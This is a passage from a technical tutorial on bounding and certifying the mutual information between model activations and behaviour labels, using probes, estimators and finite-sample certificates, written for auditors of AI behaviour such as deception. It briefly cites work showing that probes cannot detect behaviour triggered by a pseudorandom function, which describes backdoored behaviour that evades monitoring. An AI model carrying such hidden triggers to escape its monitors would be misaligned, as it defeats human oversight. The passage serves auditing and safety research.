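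In the three-point example, the whole activation has C = 1, so Hall's bound is 1 bit and Pinsker's is 0.721 bits. The output of the single threshold has C = 0.5, so Hall's bound is 0.189 bits and Pinsker's is 0.180 bits. The difference matters only when the dependence is strong.

No one can compute C for a real activation without knowing η. In practice, an auditor uses a value computed from a classifier's confusion matrix, but that matrix already gives a better bound directly. Hall's inequality is useful mainly when a theoretical argument gives only a total variation distance.

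The table compares the bounds on the three-point example, where the true mutual information is 1 bit. The second column gives each bound for the output of the best single threshold. The third gives each bound for the whole activation, using the best function or probe where the bound allows a choice.

| Bound | Single threshold (bits) | Whole activation (bits) | Equals I(X;Y) for a balanced label when |
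|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrix | 0.311 | 1 | Activations with the same output have the same probability of the behaviour |
| Fano | 0.189 | 1 | The condition above holds and both outputs have the same error rate |
| H(Y) minus cross-entropy | 0.311 if calibrated | 1 in the limit | The probe outputs the true probability |
| Correlation | 0.256 | 1 | All activations are equally informative and f is a rescaled copy of m |
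| Distance correlation | 0.256 | 0.352 | The activation takes two equally likely values |
| CKA, σ = 1 | 0.256 | 0.294 | The activation takes two equally likely values |
| Pinsker | 0.180 | 0.721 | X and Y are independent |
| Hall | 0.189 | 1 | All activations are equally informative |

If X and Y are independent, their mutual information is zero. Every bound in the table is also zero, except the cross-entropy bound, which is negative unless the probe always outputs one half.

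### Why correlation alone is not enough

The correlation bound does not extend to arbitrary real variables, for which a strong correlation does not guarantee any minimum amount of mutual information. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004) claimed that a given covariance does imply such a minimum, in the paper that introduced their nearest-neighbour estimator of mutual information. Foster and Grassberger (2010) withdrew the claim in *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information*. The stationary point in the earlier proof satisfied the right equations, but it was a saddle point rather than a minimum.

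Their counterexample puts 99% of the probability at the point (1, 1) and spreads the other 1% over a tiny round cloud centred on (0, 0). The correlation approaches 1 as the cloud narrows. But within the cloud the two variables are independent, so one variable can reveal only whether the pair is in the cloud, and the mutual information is at most h(0.01), or 0.08 bits. If the cloud's probability shrinks from 1% towards zero, the mutual information goes to zero, while the correlation can stay close to 1.

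Foster and Grassberger restore a positive bound by fixing the distribution of each variable. If both are Gaussian, the mutual information is at least −½ ln(1 − r²) nats. If both are uniform, the bound depends on the rank correlation. For example, a rank correlation of 0.52 guarantees at least 0.15 nats. Replacing the values with their ranks makes both distributions approximately uniform.

The rank version of the bound, applied to the activity of a cancer gene paired with each of 12,599 other genes across 336 conditions, formed a rough lower edge to the mutual information estimates. Two genes had rank correlations with magnitudes below 0.1 but estimates above 0.3 nats, and their plots showed strong nonlinear relations, possibly because the sample mixed two populations of cells. Estimates for other pairs fell below the bound, which revealed errors in the estimator because true mutual information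 cannot be lower than the bound. An auditor can run the same check on activations, since a mutual information estimate is wrong if it is lower than a bound from a good probe.

The counterexample does not apply to a binary label with a known frequency, because it relies on making one of the variables almost constant. As the cloud's share shrinks, the entropy of the group that a pair belongs to approaches zero, and so does the mutual information. Fixing the label's frequency fixes its entropy, which prevents this. The correlation bound holds for any distribution of the activation, including one with many coordinates or extreme outliers, because the proof uses only the probability of the behaviour given the activation.

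The Gaussian formula is not valid for a binary label. At a correlation of 0.9, it gives 1.2 bits, which is more than the label's total entropy. The correct bound for a balanced label at that correlation is 0.71 bits.

### Unbalanced labels

Most behaviours that auditors care about are rare, and the bound F(|r|) fails for rare behaviours. If activations determine a behaviour that occurs on 1% of inputs, some function of them has correlation 1 with the label. F(1) is 1 bit, but the mutual information cannot exceed the label's entropy, which is 0.081 bits.

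A replacement starts from the general formula for mutual information with a binary label, which is the mean of D(η(X)‖p). For any η,

$$D(\eta\,\|\,p)\ge\frac{\ln\frac{1-p}{p}}{1-2p}\,(\eta-p)^2\ \text{ nats}$$

To check this, subtract the right-hand side from the left and treat the result as a function of η. It is zero and flat at η = p and again at η = 1 − p. Its curvature is positive at first, then possibly negative around one half, then positive again, so it cannot dip below zero anywhere. As in the balanced case, Cauchy–Schwarz implies that the mean of (η(X) − p)² is at least r²p(1 − p). Combining the two gives

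$$I(X;Y)\ge r^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{1-2p}\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}\ \text{ nats}$$

As p approaches one half, this bound tends to r²/2 nats, the first term of F. The distance correlation or the square root of CKA can replace r, because neither is larger than the maximal correlation for any p. The frequency must be known because, for a fixed correlation, the bound shrinks to zero with p. A correlation with a binary label of unknown frequency therefore gives no positive lower bound on the mutual information.

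Hall's bound still holds for unbalanced labels, but it becomes very weak. C cannot exceed 4p(1 − p), which is about 0.04 for a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time. The table shows both bounds when the activations completely determine the label, in which case the true mutual information equals the label's entropy.

| Frequency of the behaviour | True information (bits) | Correlation bound above (bits) | Hall's bound (bits) |
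|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.721 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 0.357 | 0.096 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.067 | 0.001 |

The bounds from the confusion matrix and from cross-entropy need no adjustment, because they already use the label's actual frequency. They are the safest choice for a rare behaviour.

Researchers often avoid the problem by testing on a balanced set of examples. Their bound then applies to that set and not to deployment, where the behaviour may be much rarer. If the activations of each class have the same distribution in both settings, the bound is simple to convert. Mutual information is then a concave function of the behaviour's frequency p and equals zero at p = 0, so for p below one half it is at least 2p times its value on the balanced set. For example, a lower bound of 0.76 bits on a balanced set implies a lower bound of 0.015 bits for a behaviour that occurs on 1% of inputs, where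 the maximum is 0.081 bits.

*A Tight Lower Bound on the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber and colleagues, 2013) presents a numerical method for finding the lowest possible mutual information between a binary variable and any variable with finitely many values, such as an activation sorted into bins. The researchers recommend it when a variable's distribution is far from uniform. The user supplies a joint distribution and a limit on how far the true one may be from it, measured by the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. When the binary variable's frequency is fixed, mutual information is a convex function of the remaining probabilities, so standard software can find its minimum. The method repeats this over a fine grid of frequencies and takes the lowest result.

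The minimum can be far below the starting value. In one of their examples, a binary variable and a variable with five values share 0.111 nats, and allowing a total difference of 0.1 reduces the guaranteed amount to 0.052 nats. In another, with two binary variables, allowing a difference of 0.3 reduces it from 0.221 to 0.002 nats.

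## What a finite sample can estimate and certify

The bounds so far use population values, but an auditor has only a sample, from which they can compute an estimate or a certificate. An estimate is a best guess at the mutual information and may be too high or too low. A certificate is a lower limit computed so that it exceeds the true mutual information in at most, say, 5% of samples, whatever the distribution of activations and labels. Estimates are usually closer to the true value, but only a certificate limits the risk of reporting information that isn't there.

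### Binning and nearest neighbours

The simplest estimator sorts activations into bins, counts how often each bin occurs with each label, and puts the frequencies into the formula for mutual information. The result is biased upwards because chance differences between bins look like information. If activations and labels are independent and every bin is well filled, the average estimate with K bins, a binary label and n examples is about

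$$\frac{K-1}{2n}\ \text{nats}$$

With 100 bins and 1,000 examples, this bias is about 0.07 bits, which an auditor could subtract. But the number of bins grows exponentially with dimension. Four bins on each of ten projections make about a million bins, so nearly every example has a bin to itself and the bin determines its label. The estimate is then close to 1 bit even if the labels are coin flips.

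Nearest-neighbour estimators adapt the resolution to the data. The best known is KSG, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. A 2014 variant by Brian Ross handles a discrete label. For each example, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour with the same label, then counts the number m of examples with any label within that distance. If n_y examples share the example's label, the estimate is

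$$\hat I=\psi(n)+\psi(k)-\big\langle\psi(n_y)+\psi(m)\big\rangle\ \text{nats}$$

The angle brackets denote an average over examples, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. Suppose the labels are balanced. If an example's neighbours all share its label, m equals k and the estimate is about ln 2 nats, or 1 bit. If the labels are thoroughly mixed, m is about 2k and the estimate is about 0.

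This works well when nearby activations tend to have the same label. In high dimension, most of the distance between two activations may be unrelated to the behaviour, which is also a problem for distance correlation. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) note in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that traditional estimators often fail when the two variables together have more than about ten dimensions, because the number of examples needed grows exponentially with dimension.

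### Neural estimators

Neural estimators train a network to tell real pairs (x, y) from shuffled ones, in which x and y come from different examples. Most of them rest on a formula that Donsker and Varadhan published in 1983:

$$I(X;Y)=\sup_T\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T(X,Y)]-\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T(X,Y)}\big]\Big\}$$

T, often called the critic, is any function that scores a pair. Every critic gives a lower bound in the population. The best critic is the logarithm of how many times more likely a pair is among real pairs than among shuffled ones.

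MINE, the mutual information neural estimator, replaces both averages with sample averages and trains T by gradient ascent. InfoNCE uses batches of K pairs instead. For each x, the critic has to pick the true y from the K in the batch, and the estimate is ln K minus the cross-entropy of that choice. Since cross-entropy is never negative, the estimate can't exceed ln K, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128.

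For a binary behaviour, the formula gives nothing very new. Take a probe with output probabilities q(y|x) and use the critic

$$T(x,y)=\ln\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$$

The first average is then H(Y) minus the probe's cross-entropy. In the second, the p(y) in the denominator cancels the frequency of y among shuffled pairs, leaving the sum of the probe's two probabilities, which is 1, so its logarithm is 0. The Donsker–Varadhan bound therefore equals the cross-entropy bound from the previous section, and an auditor who has trained a good classifier has already done most of what MINE would do. Neural estimators are more useful when Y is also a large object, such as a whole response or another layer's activation.

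### How large the errors are

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) tested these estimators on data with known mutual information. The data most like activations were a neural network's embeddings of small photographs in ten classes. The experimenters paired the photographs so that the two images in each pair shared information only about their classes, and varied how strongly the classes depended on each other. The table gives the errors in nats. For comparison, a balanced binary label has an entropy of 0.69 nats.

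| Estimator | 16 dimensions: truth 0 | truth 0.5 | truth 2.3 | 512 dimensions: truth 0 | truth 0.5 | truth 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | too slow | too slow | too slow |
| WKL, another nearest-neighbour method | 0.00 | 0.50 | 2.30 | too slow | too slow | too slow |
| MINE | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| InfoNCE | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
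| MINDE-C, a diffusion model | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.12 | unstable | unstable | unstable |
| MINDE-J, a diffusion model | 4.06 | 4.10 | 6.50 | unstable | unstable | unstable |

MINE and InfoNCE have errors small enough for most purposes, but two other methods failed in ways that a user who didn't know the true value might not notice. WKL's error equals the true value in every column, as it would if the method always returned zero. MINDE-J was off by about 4 nats when the two embeddings were independent.

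The benchmark's embeddings probably make the task easy, since the class is simple to read from them. On raw images of handwritten digits, MINE's error at a true value of 2.3 nats was 0.40. When pairs shared brightness instead of class, its error at 5 nats was 2.30, compared with 0.93 for MINDE-C. Foresti and colleagues conclude that no estimator is best in every setting, and recommend compressing the data first, even for neural methods.

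They also point out that some distributions are hard for almost any estimator, because mutual information is an average of a quantity that can vary a lot between examples. Rare behaviours cause this problem. Suppose activations determine a behaviour that occurs on 1% of inputs. Each positive example contributes 6.6 bits to the average and each negative 0.014 bits, so the estimate depends mostly on how many positives are in the sample. With 1,000 examples, even an estimator given the exact contribution of every example would have a standard error of about 0.02 bits, a quarter of the true value of 0.081 bits.

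### Deciding when to trust an estimate

Outside a benchmark nobody knows the true value, so the estimate has to be checked in some other way. Abdelaleem and colleagues propose a protocol for neural estimators:

1. Train the critic on one part of the data and track its estimate on a held-out part. Stop at the epoch where the held-out estimate peaks, and record the estimate on the training part at that epoch.
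2. Repeat this on random subsets: the whole dataset, then halves, thirds, and so on down to tenths.
3. Repeat with larger critics until the estimate stops rising.
4. Plot the estimate against the number of subsets. If the points lie on a straight line, extend it to zero subsets, which corresponds to unlimited data. If they don't, report that the estimation failed.

The last step works because, with enough data, the bias of many estimators is roughly proportional to one over the sample size. A curved plot means the sample is still too small for this to hold.

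The main test used two 500-dimensional variables generated from ten hidden ones, with a true mutual information of 4 bits. The protocol estimated 4.12 ± 0.23 bits from 256 examples and 3.71 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384. The larger sample gave a narrower interval but a less accurate estimate, and Abdelaleem and colleagues attribute the larger error to a batch size too small to pick up fine detail. On pairs of noisy digit images that shared only the digit, the protocol estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, against a true value of 3.32.

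These successes depended on having few hidden variables. When the experimenters spread the same 4 bits over 100 hidden variables, the estimate stayed far below 4 bits even with about 100,000 examples. With 500, it was close to zero. So the protocol works on high-dimensional activations if the relation to Y involves only a few directions, as it did in the BlueDot network.

Step 1 is the most questionable part, because the critic has partly fitted noise in the training data, so its value on those data isn't a lower bound. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that the held-out peak selects the right resolution, and that the training value then estimates the information visible at that resolution. They report that the procedure never significantly overestimated the true value. However, SMILE, a version of MINE that limits the critic's output, badly overestimated a true value of 8 bits with the same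 stopping rule. The procedure gives a checked estimate, but no theorem limits how often that estimate is too high.

An auditor with a binary label can use the subsampling step with little extra work. The auditor retrains the probe on a half, a quarter and an eighth of the training data and plots the held-out estimate against sample size. If the estimate is still rising at the full sample, the activations probably contain more information about the label than the estimate shows.

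### Two uses inside networks

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, used a counting estimator to study how far ahead a language model plans. Their X is the whole prompt's activations at every layer except the last, and their Y is the last-layer activation at a token the model generates later. Both are too large to bin directly, so the researchers trained an autoencoder to compress each one to a single code from a finite list, from which a decoder could approximately reconstruct the original. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and computed the mutual information from the counts.

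The models were small transformers trained on specific tasks. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the information shared by the prompt's code and the code for a later token fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. When the model had to find a path between two nodes of a graph, the information did not decay steadily. For short paths, the prompt's code carried more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal.

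Each graph also had two correct paths and a decoy. On graphs that the model solved, the prompt's code shared more information with the correct path the model didn't choose than with the decoy. It shared 6 to 8 times as much when paths were short, and about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much when they were long. Counting bias can't easily explain this, because adding a similar amount to both quantities pushes their ratio towards 1.

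The decay in the grammar task is harder to interpret. As with step-by-step reasoning, the prompt determines every later activation if the model always picks its most likely next token, so the decay is only in the information that survives compression to one code. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues accept that the absolute values mean little, since the size of the code list caps them and compression discards information, and they rely only on comparisons within a setting. But these comparisons can also mislead, because each code gives a lower bound on the information in the activations behind it, and one lower bound can exceed another even when the true values are equal or in the opposite order.

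Knauer and Rodner (2026, *In Search of Grandmother Cells*) also relied on comparisons, but between single neurons. They studied TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, using hospital records labelled with diagnostic codes. For each diagnosis, they ranked all 2,304 neurons by estimated mutual information with it. A neuron's surprisal for a diagnosis is minus the logarithm of the fraction of neurons that score at least as high. Its selectivity for it is that surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for all diagnoses.

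Permutation tests get their null distribution by shuffling, but Knauer and Rodner derived theirs mathematically. If no neuron is preferentially associated with any of C diagnoses, a selectivity of s or more occurs with probability

$$(1-s)^{C-1}$$

For each of four prediction tasks, they picked the neuron-diagnosis pair with the best combination of surprisal and selectivity, then corrected its p-value for the number of pairs searched. Two of the four pairs were significant. The clearer one linked a neuron in the last layer to congenital malformations, with a selectivity of 0.73 and a corrected p-value of about 0.000002.

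Surprisal can't show that a neuron carries information about a diagnosis, because it depends only on the neuron's rank. Some neuron comes first even when the labels are random, and it gets the maximum surprisal of ln 2,304, or 7.74. After the correction for multiple tests, even this maximum is never significant, so significance depends entirely on selectivity, as Knauer and Rodner acknowledge. Their formula also treats neurons as independent of each other, and diagnoses likewise, although neurons in one layer often respond alike and diagnoses overlap. Shuffling patients' labels would avoid this assumption and also test whether there is any dependence at all.

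### Building a certificate

A held-out test set is enough for a certificate about a single behaviour label. Assume the behaviour occurs on half of the inputs.

1. Split the examples at random into two halves.
2. Train the probe on the first half. Make every other choice there too, including the layer, the token position and the threshold.
3. Run the finished probe once on the n examples in the second half, and record its accuracy â.
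4. Compute a lower confidence limit on the probe's true accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any average of independent values between 0 and 1, gives

$$a_{\text{low}}=\hat a-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where δ is the accepted risk of error, here 5%.

5. Insert the limit into Fano's bound. If it is above one half, then with 95% confidence

$$I(X;Y)\ge 1-h(1-a_{\text{low}})\ \text{bits}$$

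Once the probe has been trained on the training half and fixed, each test example is an independent trial that the probe gets right or wrong, and the only unknown is its success rate. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how the activations are distributed, how many coordinates they have, or how the probe works.

Suppose the probe is right on 80% of test examples. With 1,000 examples, the square root is 0.039, the accuracy limit is 76.1%, and the certificate is 0.21 bits. The table also shows an exact binomial limit, which replaces step 4 with the lowest true accuracy that would produce a result at least this good 5% of the time or more.

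| Test examples | Accuracy limit (Hoeffding) | Certified information (bits) | Certified with the exact binomial limit (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67.8% | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 76.1% | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 78.8% | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| No sampling error | 80% | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Allowing for a finite sample also lowers the information that a high accuracy can certify. The BlueDot probe's accuracy of 0.96 gave 0.76 bits when treated as exact. If that accuracy were measured on 500 held-out texts, Hoeffding's limit would reduce the certified amount to 0.55 bits.

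An auditor can easily invalidate the procedure by accident. If the auditor tests a probe for each of 32 layers on the second half and reports the best result, the auditor must divide the allowed risk of error by 32. With 1,000 examples, this lowers the certificate modestly, from 0.21 to 0.18 bits. Paraphrases of one prompt must stay in the same half, just as they must stay together in a permutation test. The sample size n should then be the number of prompts, with accuracy averaged over each prompt's paraphrases.

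The calculation also depends on the label's frequency. If the experimenter chose exactly 500 positive and 500 negative test examples, the frequency is one half by design and the calculation holds for that mix. If the frequency is itself an estimate, the auditor also needs a confidence limit on it and must split the 5% between the two limits. In the case with 1,000 test examples, half of them positive, this gives about 0.19 bits.

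Cross-entropy can replace accuracy only if the probe's confidence is limited. Without this limit, a single test example can have an arbitrarily large loss, and no finite sample can rule out such examples. Restricting the probe's outputs to between 1% and 99% bounds the loss, but with 1,000 examples Hoeffding's allowance is still about 0.26 bits, nearly all of the 0.28 bits in this example. Restricting the outputs to 20% and 80% reduces the allowance to 0.08 bits and gives a certificate of 0.20 bits, almost the same as Fano's.

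For rare behaviours, where Fano's bound is poor, a certificate should use the whole confusion matrix. Stefani, Huber and colleagues (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information*, derive intervals for two variables with finitely many values, with no condition on the distribution or the sample size. They start from a limit on how far the observed table can be from the true one. For a table with M cells, the absolute differences between the two add up to no more than

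$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2^{M}-2}{\delta}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. They then bound how much the mutual information can change over that distance.

Their second numerical example resembles a probe for an uncommon behaviour. One variable is positive 10% of the time, and the other agrees with it 80% of the time, whichever value the first takes. The true mutual information is 0.105 bits. Fano's bound is negative here, because always predicting the common value would be right more often than the second variable is. From 100,000 examples, their simplest interval runs from −0.047 to 0.256 bits, so it doesn't certify any mutual information either. Their numerical method, which searches for the lowest mutual information compatible with the observed table, gives a lower limit of 0.087 bits.

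The simplest interval is too wide to be useful at ordinary sample sizes. With a two-by-two table and 1,000 examples, it extends almost a full bit in each direction.

### The ceiling on any certificate

An auditor might hope to certify much more than 1 bit by replacing the yes-or-no label with something richer, such as the model's entire response. There is a hard limit on this. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that turns N examples into a lower limit on mutual information and is correct with probability at least 99% for every distribution. They prove that, for N of at least 50, the limit it reports is no more than

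$$2\ln N+5\ \text{nats}$$

with probability at least 96%, however large the true mutual information is.

McAllester and Stratos prove this by constructing a second distribution that has little mutual information but produces samples that look like those from the true distribution. They keep the most probable outcomes of the true distribution, on the order of N² of them, and spread the remaining probability evenly over an equal number of other outcomes. A sample of N examples rarely contains any of the improbable outcomes twice, so the pattern of repeats looks the same under both distributions. A procedure that is valid for the second distribution must return a small value on its samples, so it must also return a small value on samples from the true distribution.

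A small change to the argument makes it shorter, and covers procedures that use more than the pattern of repeats:

1. Draw N² examples from the true distribution and put them in an urn. Drawing from the urn is itself a distribution, with at most N² outcomes. Its mutual information is at most the entropy of one variable, which is at most ln N², or 2 ln N.
2. Draw N examples from the urn, replacing each one after drawing it. The procedure is valid for every distribution, including this one, so it reports more than 2 ln N at most 1% of the time.
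3. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs of draws, and each pair picks the same item with probability 1/N². The chance of any repeat is therefore below one half.
4. When there is no repeat, the N draws are an ordinary sample from the true distribution. On ordinary samples, the procedure can therefore report more than 2 ln N at most 2% of the time, or the total in step 2 would exceed 1%.

The ceiling doesn't matter for a binary behaviour, because it is already about 18 bits at 50 examples and the label's entropy is at most 1 bit. The obstacle is ordinary sampling error.

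For whole responses, this ceiling can be far below the true mutual information. If a 200-token response has 2 bits of entropy per token and the activations determine it completely, the mutual information is 400 bits. A million examples can certify at most 47 bits, and certifying all 400 would take about 10⁵⁹ examples. Estimates can exceed the ceiling if they rely on assumptions, such as a particular model of the response, but then they are only as reliable as those assumptions.

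The second term of the Donsker–Varadhan formula is the logarithm of an average of exponentials, and a very rare pair with a high score can dominate that average. An event with probability 1/N is absent from a sample of N at least a quarter of the time. A reliable lower limit therefore has to allow for one such unseen pair with the highest possible score, and McAllester and Stratos show that the limit can then be at most ln N nats. The 2018 paper that introduced MINE claimed that the sample size the method requires grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos trace this claim to a step that applied Hoeffding's inequality to the exponential of the score but used the range of the score itself. When this error is corrected, the required sample size grows exponentially with the range of the score.

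Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, connect the ceiling to a practical failure. Networks trained to maximise a mutual information bound between images often represent only a few of the objects in a scene, since a few are enough to pick out the matching image from a random batch. They replaced the bound with a measure that compares ordinary averages instead of exponentials:

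$$\sup_f\big\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[f(X,Y)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}[f(X,Y)]\big\}$$

Here the values of f at two inputs can differ by at most the distance between those inputs. This measure depends on the geometry of the activations, as distance correlation does, and multiplying every activation by ten changes it.

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, generalise the ceiling to a whole family of measures called f-mutual information. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0,

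$$I_f(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}P(x)P(y)\,f\!\left(\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}\right)$$

Choosing f(t) = t ln t gives ordinary mutual information. Choosing f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives the total variation distance between real and shuffled pairs, which is half of Hall's correlation distance. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/k, no distribution-free lower limit based on the pattern of repeats exceeds

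$$\frac{f(m)}{m}+\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)f(0),\qquad m=2kN^2$$

For ordinary mutual information this is ln m, the same logarithmic ceiling as before. For total variation it is 1 − 1/m, which is barely a restriction because total variation can never exceed 1.

Total variation is also easy to certify. A fixed critic labels pairs as real or shuffled, and we measure its accuracy on each kind. In the population, the sum of the two accuracies minus 1 never exceeds the total variation distance, and the sampling error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of pairs. If a critic is right on 85% of 1,000 real pairs and 85% of 1,000 independent shuffled pairs, the estimate is 0.70 and Hoeffding's 95% lower limit is about 0.65. Robertson and Koyejo used a language model as the critic and asked it whether two texts came from the same source.

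The ceiling does not apply to total variation, because total variation barely changes once the shared information is large. If X and Y are identical and take a thousand equally likely values, they share about 10 bits, and the total variation distance between their joint distribution and the product of their marginals is 0.999. At 400 bits the distance is almost exactly 1, an increase of only 0.001. A bounded measure can therefore certify that a response depends strongly on the activations, but not how many bits they share.

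### Why no sample can certify absence

An auditor who finds nothing would want to certify an upper limit instead, such as "the activations contain at most 0.1 bits about deception". For continuous activations, no useful limit of this kind holds for every distribution.

Suppose a procedure computes an upper limit on the mutual information between an activation X and a label Y from n examples, and the limit is correct at least 95% of the time for every distribution. In the first case, let X be continuous and Y a fair coin flip independent of X, so the mutual information is 0. In the second case, divide activation space into many equally likely cells and give every activation in a cell the same label, chosen by one coin flip per cell. The activation now determines the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. With enough cells, the chance that two of the n examples share a cell is negligible,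 and when none do, their labels are independent coin flips, exactly as in the first case. The procedure must report at least 1 bit about 95% of the time in the second case, so it must do the same in the first. That limit is uninformative because mutual information with a binary label can never exceed 1 bit.

When an activation has many coordinates, even large cells can be unlikely to contain more than one example. If 40 coordinates have independent signs, each positive half the time, the signs alone define about a trillion equally likely cells. Among 1,000 examples, the chance that at least two share a cell is about one in two million.

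Stefani and colleagues give both a lower and an upper limit on information when the variables have finitely many values, but sorting continuous activations into a modest number of bins provides only the lower one. By the data-processing inequality, the bins can't contain more information than the activations, but they can contain much less.

Upper bounds based on error rates fail for a related reason. Hellman and Raviv proved in 1970 that if ε* is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve, then

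$$I(X;Y)\le H(Y)-2\varepsilon^*$$

With a balanced label and a best possible accuracy of 80%, this gives at most 0.6 bits. But a probe with 80% accuracy shows only that ε* is 20% or less. A better classifier may exist, and if ε* is really 0, the upper bound is 1 bit. An auditor who uses a probe's error rate as ε* is therefore assuming that no other classifier could do better.

A sample can rule out a good probe within a limited list, but not outside it. Suppose an auditor fixes 1,000 probes in advance, tests them all on the same 1,000 examples, and finds that the best has an accuracy of 55%. Dividing the 5% risk of error among the probes gives each a margin of 7 percentage points, so the auditor can be 95% confident that none of them has a true accuracy above about 62%.

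Even unlimited data would not always be enough, because extracting the information may take too much computation. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) restates a standard cryptographic result in terms of probes. If a pseudorandom function determines which inputs trigger a behaviour, no probe that runs in polynomial time can predict the trigger noticeably better than chance.

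## Linear and nonlinear readings compared on real behaviours

Mutual information measures everything the activations contain about a behaviour, including what no practical probe could extract, such as the output of a pseudorandom function. In 2020 Xu and colleagues defined V-information, or usable information, which measures only what a chosen kind of probe can extract. Researchers can use it to compare linear and nonlinear probes in bits.

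### Usable information

Let V be a family of probes that includes the constant ones, such as all logistic probes. The usable information is the drop in cross-entropy from the best constant probe to the best probe in the family:

$$I_V(X\to Y)=H(Y)-\min_{q\in V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(Y\mid X)\big]$$

The information that a family of probes can extract about a behaviour lies between 0 and I(X;Y), and it reaches I(X;Y) if the family contains the true probability of the behaviour. Unlike mutual information, it can rise as a network processes its activations. In the three-point example, logistic probes extract 0 bits from X and up to 1 bit from |X|.

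Now take a linear family L and a nonlinear family N that contains it. The label's entropy cancels, so the advantage of the nonlinear family is a difference between two cross-entropies:

$$I_N-I_L=\text{cross-entropy}_L-\text{cross-entropy}_N$$

An auditor estimates this gap by training both probes on the same examples, recalibrating both on a second set, and averaging the difference between their losses on a third. Comparing the losses example by example reduces the sampling error, since both probes tend to have high loss on the same inputs. A badly trained linear probe inflates the estimate, and an overfitted nonlinear probe can make it negative.

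Few studies publish cross-entropy, but a linear probe's accuracy is enough to bound how much information any other probe could add. If the linear probe has error rate ε, its yes-or-no output leaves at most h(ε) bits of uncertainty about the label, where h is the binary entropy function. This holds whatever the balance of the labels. For a linear probe that is right 99% of the time, the bound is about 0.08 bits.

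AUROC also converts to a lower bound in bits. Let J be the largest gap, over all thresholds, between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate never rises more than J above the diagonal, so the area A under it is at most 1 − (1 − J)²/2. Rearranging this shows that, at the best threshold, the average of the two error rates is at most √((1 − A)/2). For a balanced label, Fano's bound then gives

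$$I(X;Y)\ge 1-h\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1-A}{2}}\right)\ \text{bits}$$

For example, an AUROC of 0.975 guarantees at least 0.49 bits. If the AUROC is below one half, the bound applies after the score is reversed. The conversions below use this bound or Fano's, and treat published scores as exact unless a confidence level is stated.

### Training accuracy with more coordinates than examples

When coordinates outnumber examples, a comparison on training data would show no gap between linear and nonlinear probes. A linear probe on d coordinates can fit any labelling of up to d + 1 examples if the activations are in general position.

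Training accuracy may be uninformative even with twice that many examples. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a linear probe can fit exactly half of all possible labellings when n = 2(d + 1). With 4,096 coordinates, coin-flip labels on 8,194 examples are therefore linearly separable half the time.

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 activations with the three-point code in one coordinate and noise in the other 4,095. A linear probe and a neural probe both fit the training labels perfectly, the linear probe by using the noise. The gap between them on the training data is zero, although the true gap is 1 bit. On new data, the linear probe falls to about chance.

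### Which nonlinear probes to compare

A neural network with enough hidden units can fit almost any function, so the family of all nonlinear probes is too broad to be useful. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proposes a symmetry criterion, under which changing the coordinates of the activations should not change what a family of probes can read.

Their argument starts from two models that give identical output scores on every input. One computes its scores as Λx and the other as Λ*x*, where x and x* are the final activations and Λ and Λ* are the last-layer matrices, so Λ*x* = Λx. If Λ* has full rank, it has a left inverse, so x* is a fixed matrix times x. If Λ also has full rank and the activations span the whole space, this fixed matrix is invertible. Adding constants to the output scores also allows a shift. The two models can therefore store the same information in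 coordinates that differ by any invertible affine map, which is an invertible linear map plus a shift.

Lee and Kondor then require the family to be a finite-dimensional linear space, meaning that its scores are weighted sums of a fixed, finite list of functions. They prove that only polynomials up to some chosen degree meet both requirements. In one dimension, for example, shifting x² by 1 gives x² − 2x + 1, which is still a weighted sum of x², x and 1. Shifting |x| gives |x − 1|, |x − 2| and so on, and no finite list of functions can generate them all. Shifting an exponential only multiplies it by a constant, but rescaling its input gives new exponentials that no finite list can generate. Linear probes are the family of degree 1, and quadratic probes are the family of degree 2.

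This is a good argument for trying a quadratic probe, but a weaker one against neural probes. A neural probe with 256 hidden units keeps that form after an affine change of coordinates, because its first layer can absorb the change. The theorem excludes it only because adding two such probes gives one with 512 units. Ordinary training also breaks the symmetry for linear probes, because the effect of a penalty on large weights depends on the scale of each coordinate. Multiplying a coordinate by 10 reduces the weight it needs tenfold. The proof about equivalent models applies to the final layer, while most probes read middle layers.

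A full quadratic probe has too many products to be practical, so Lee and Kondor use a low-rank version. With one product it is

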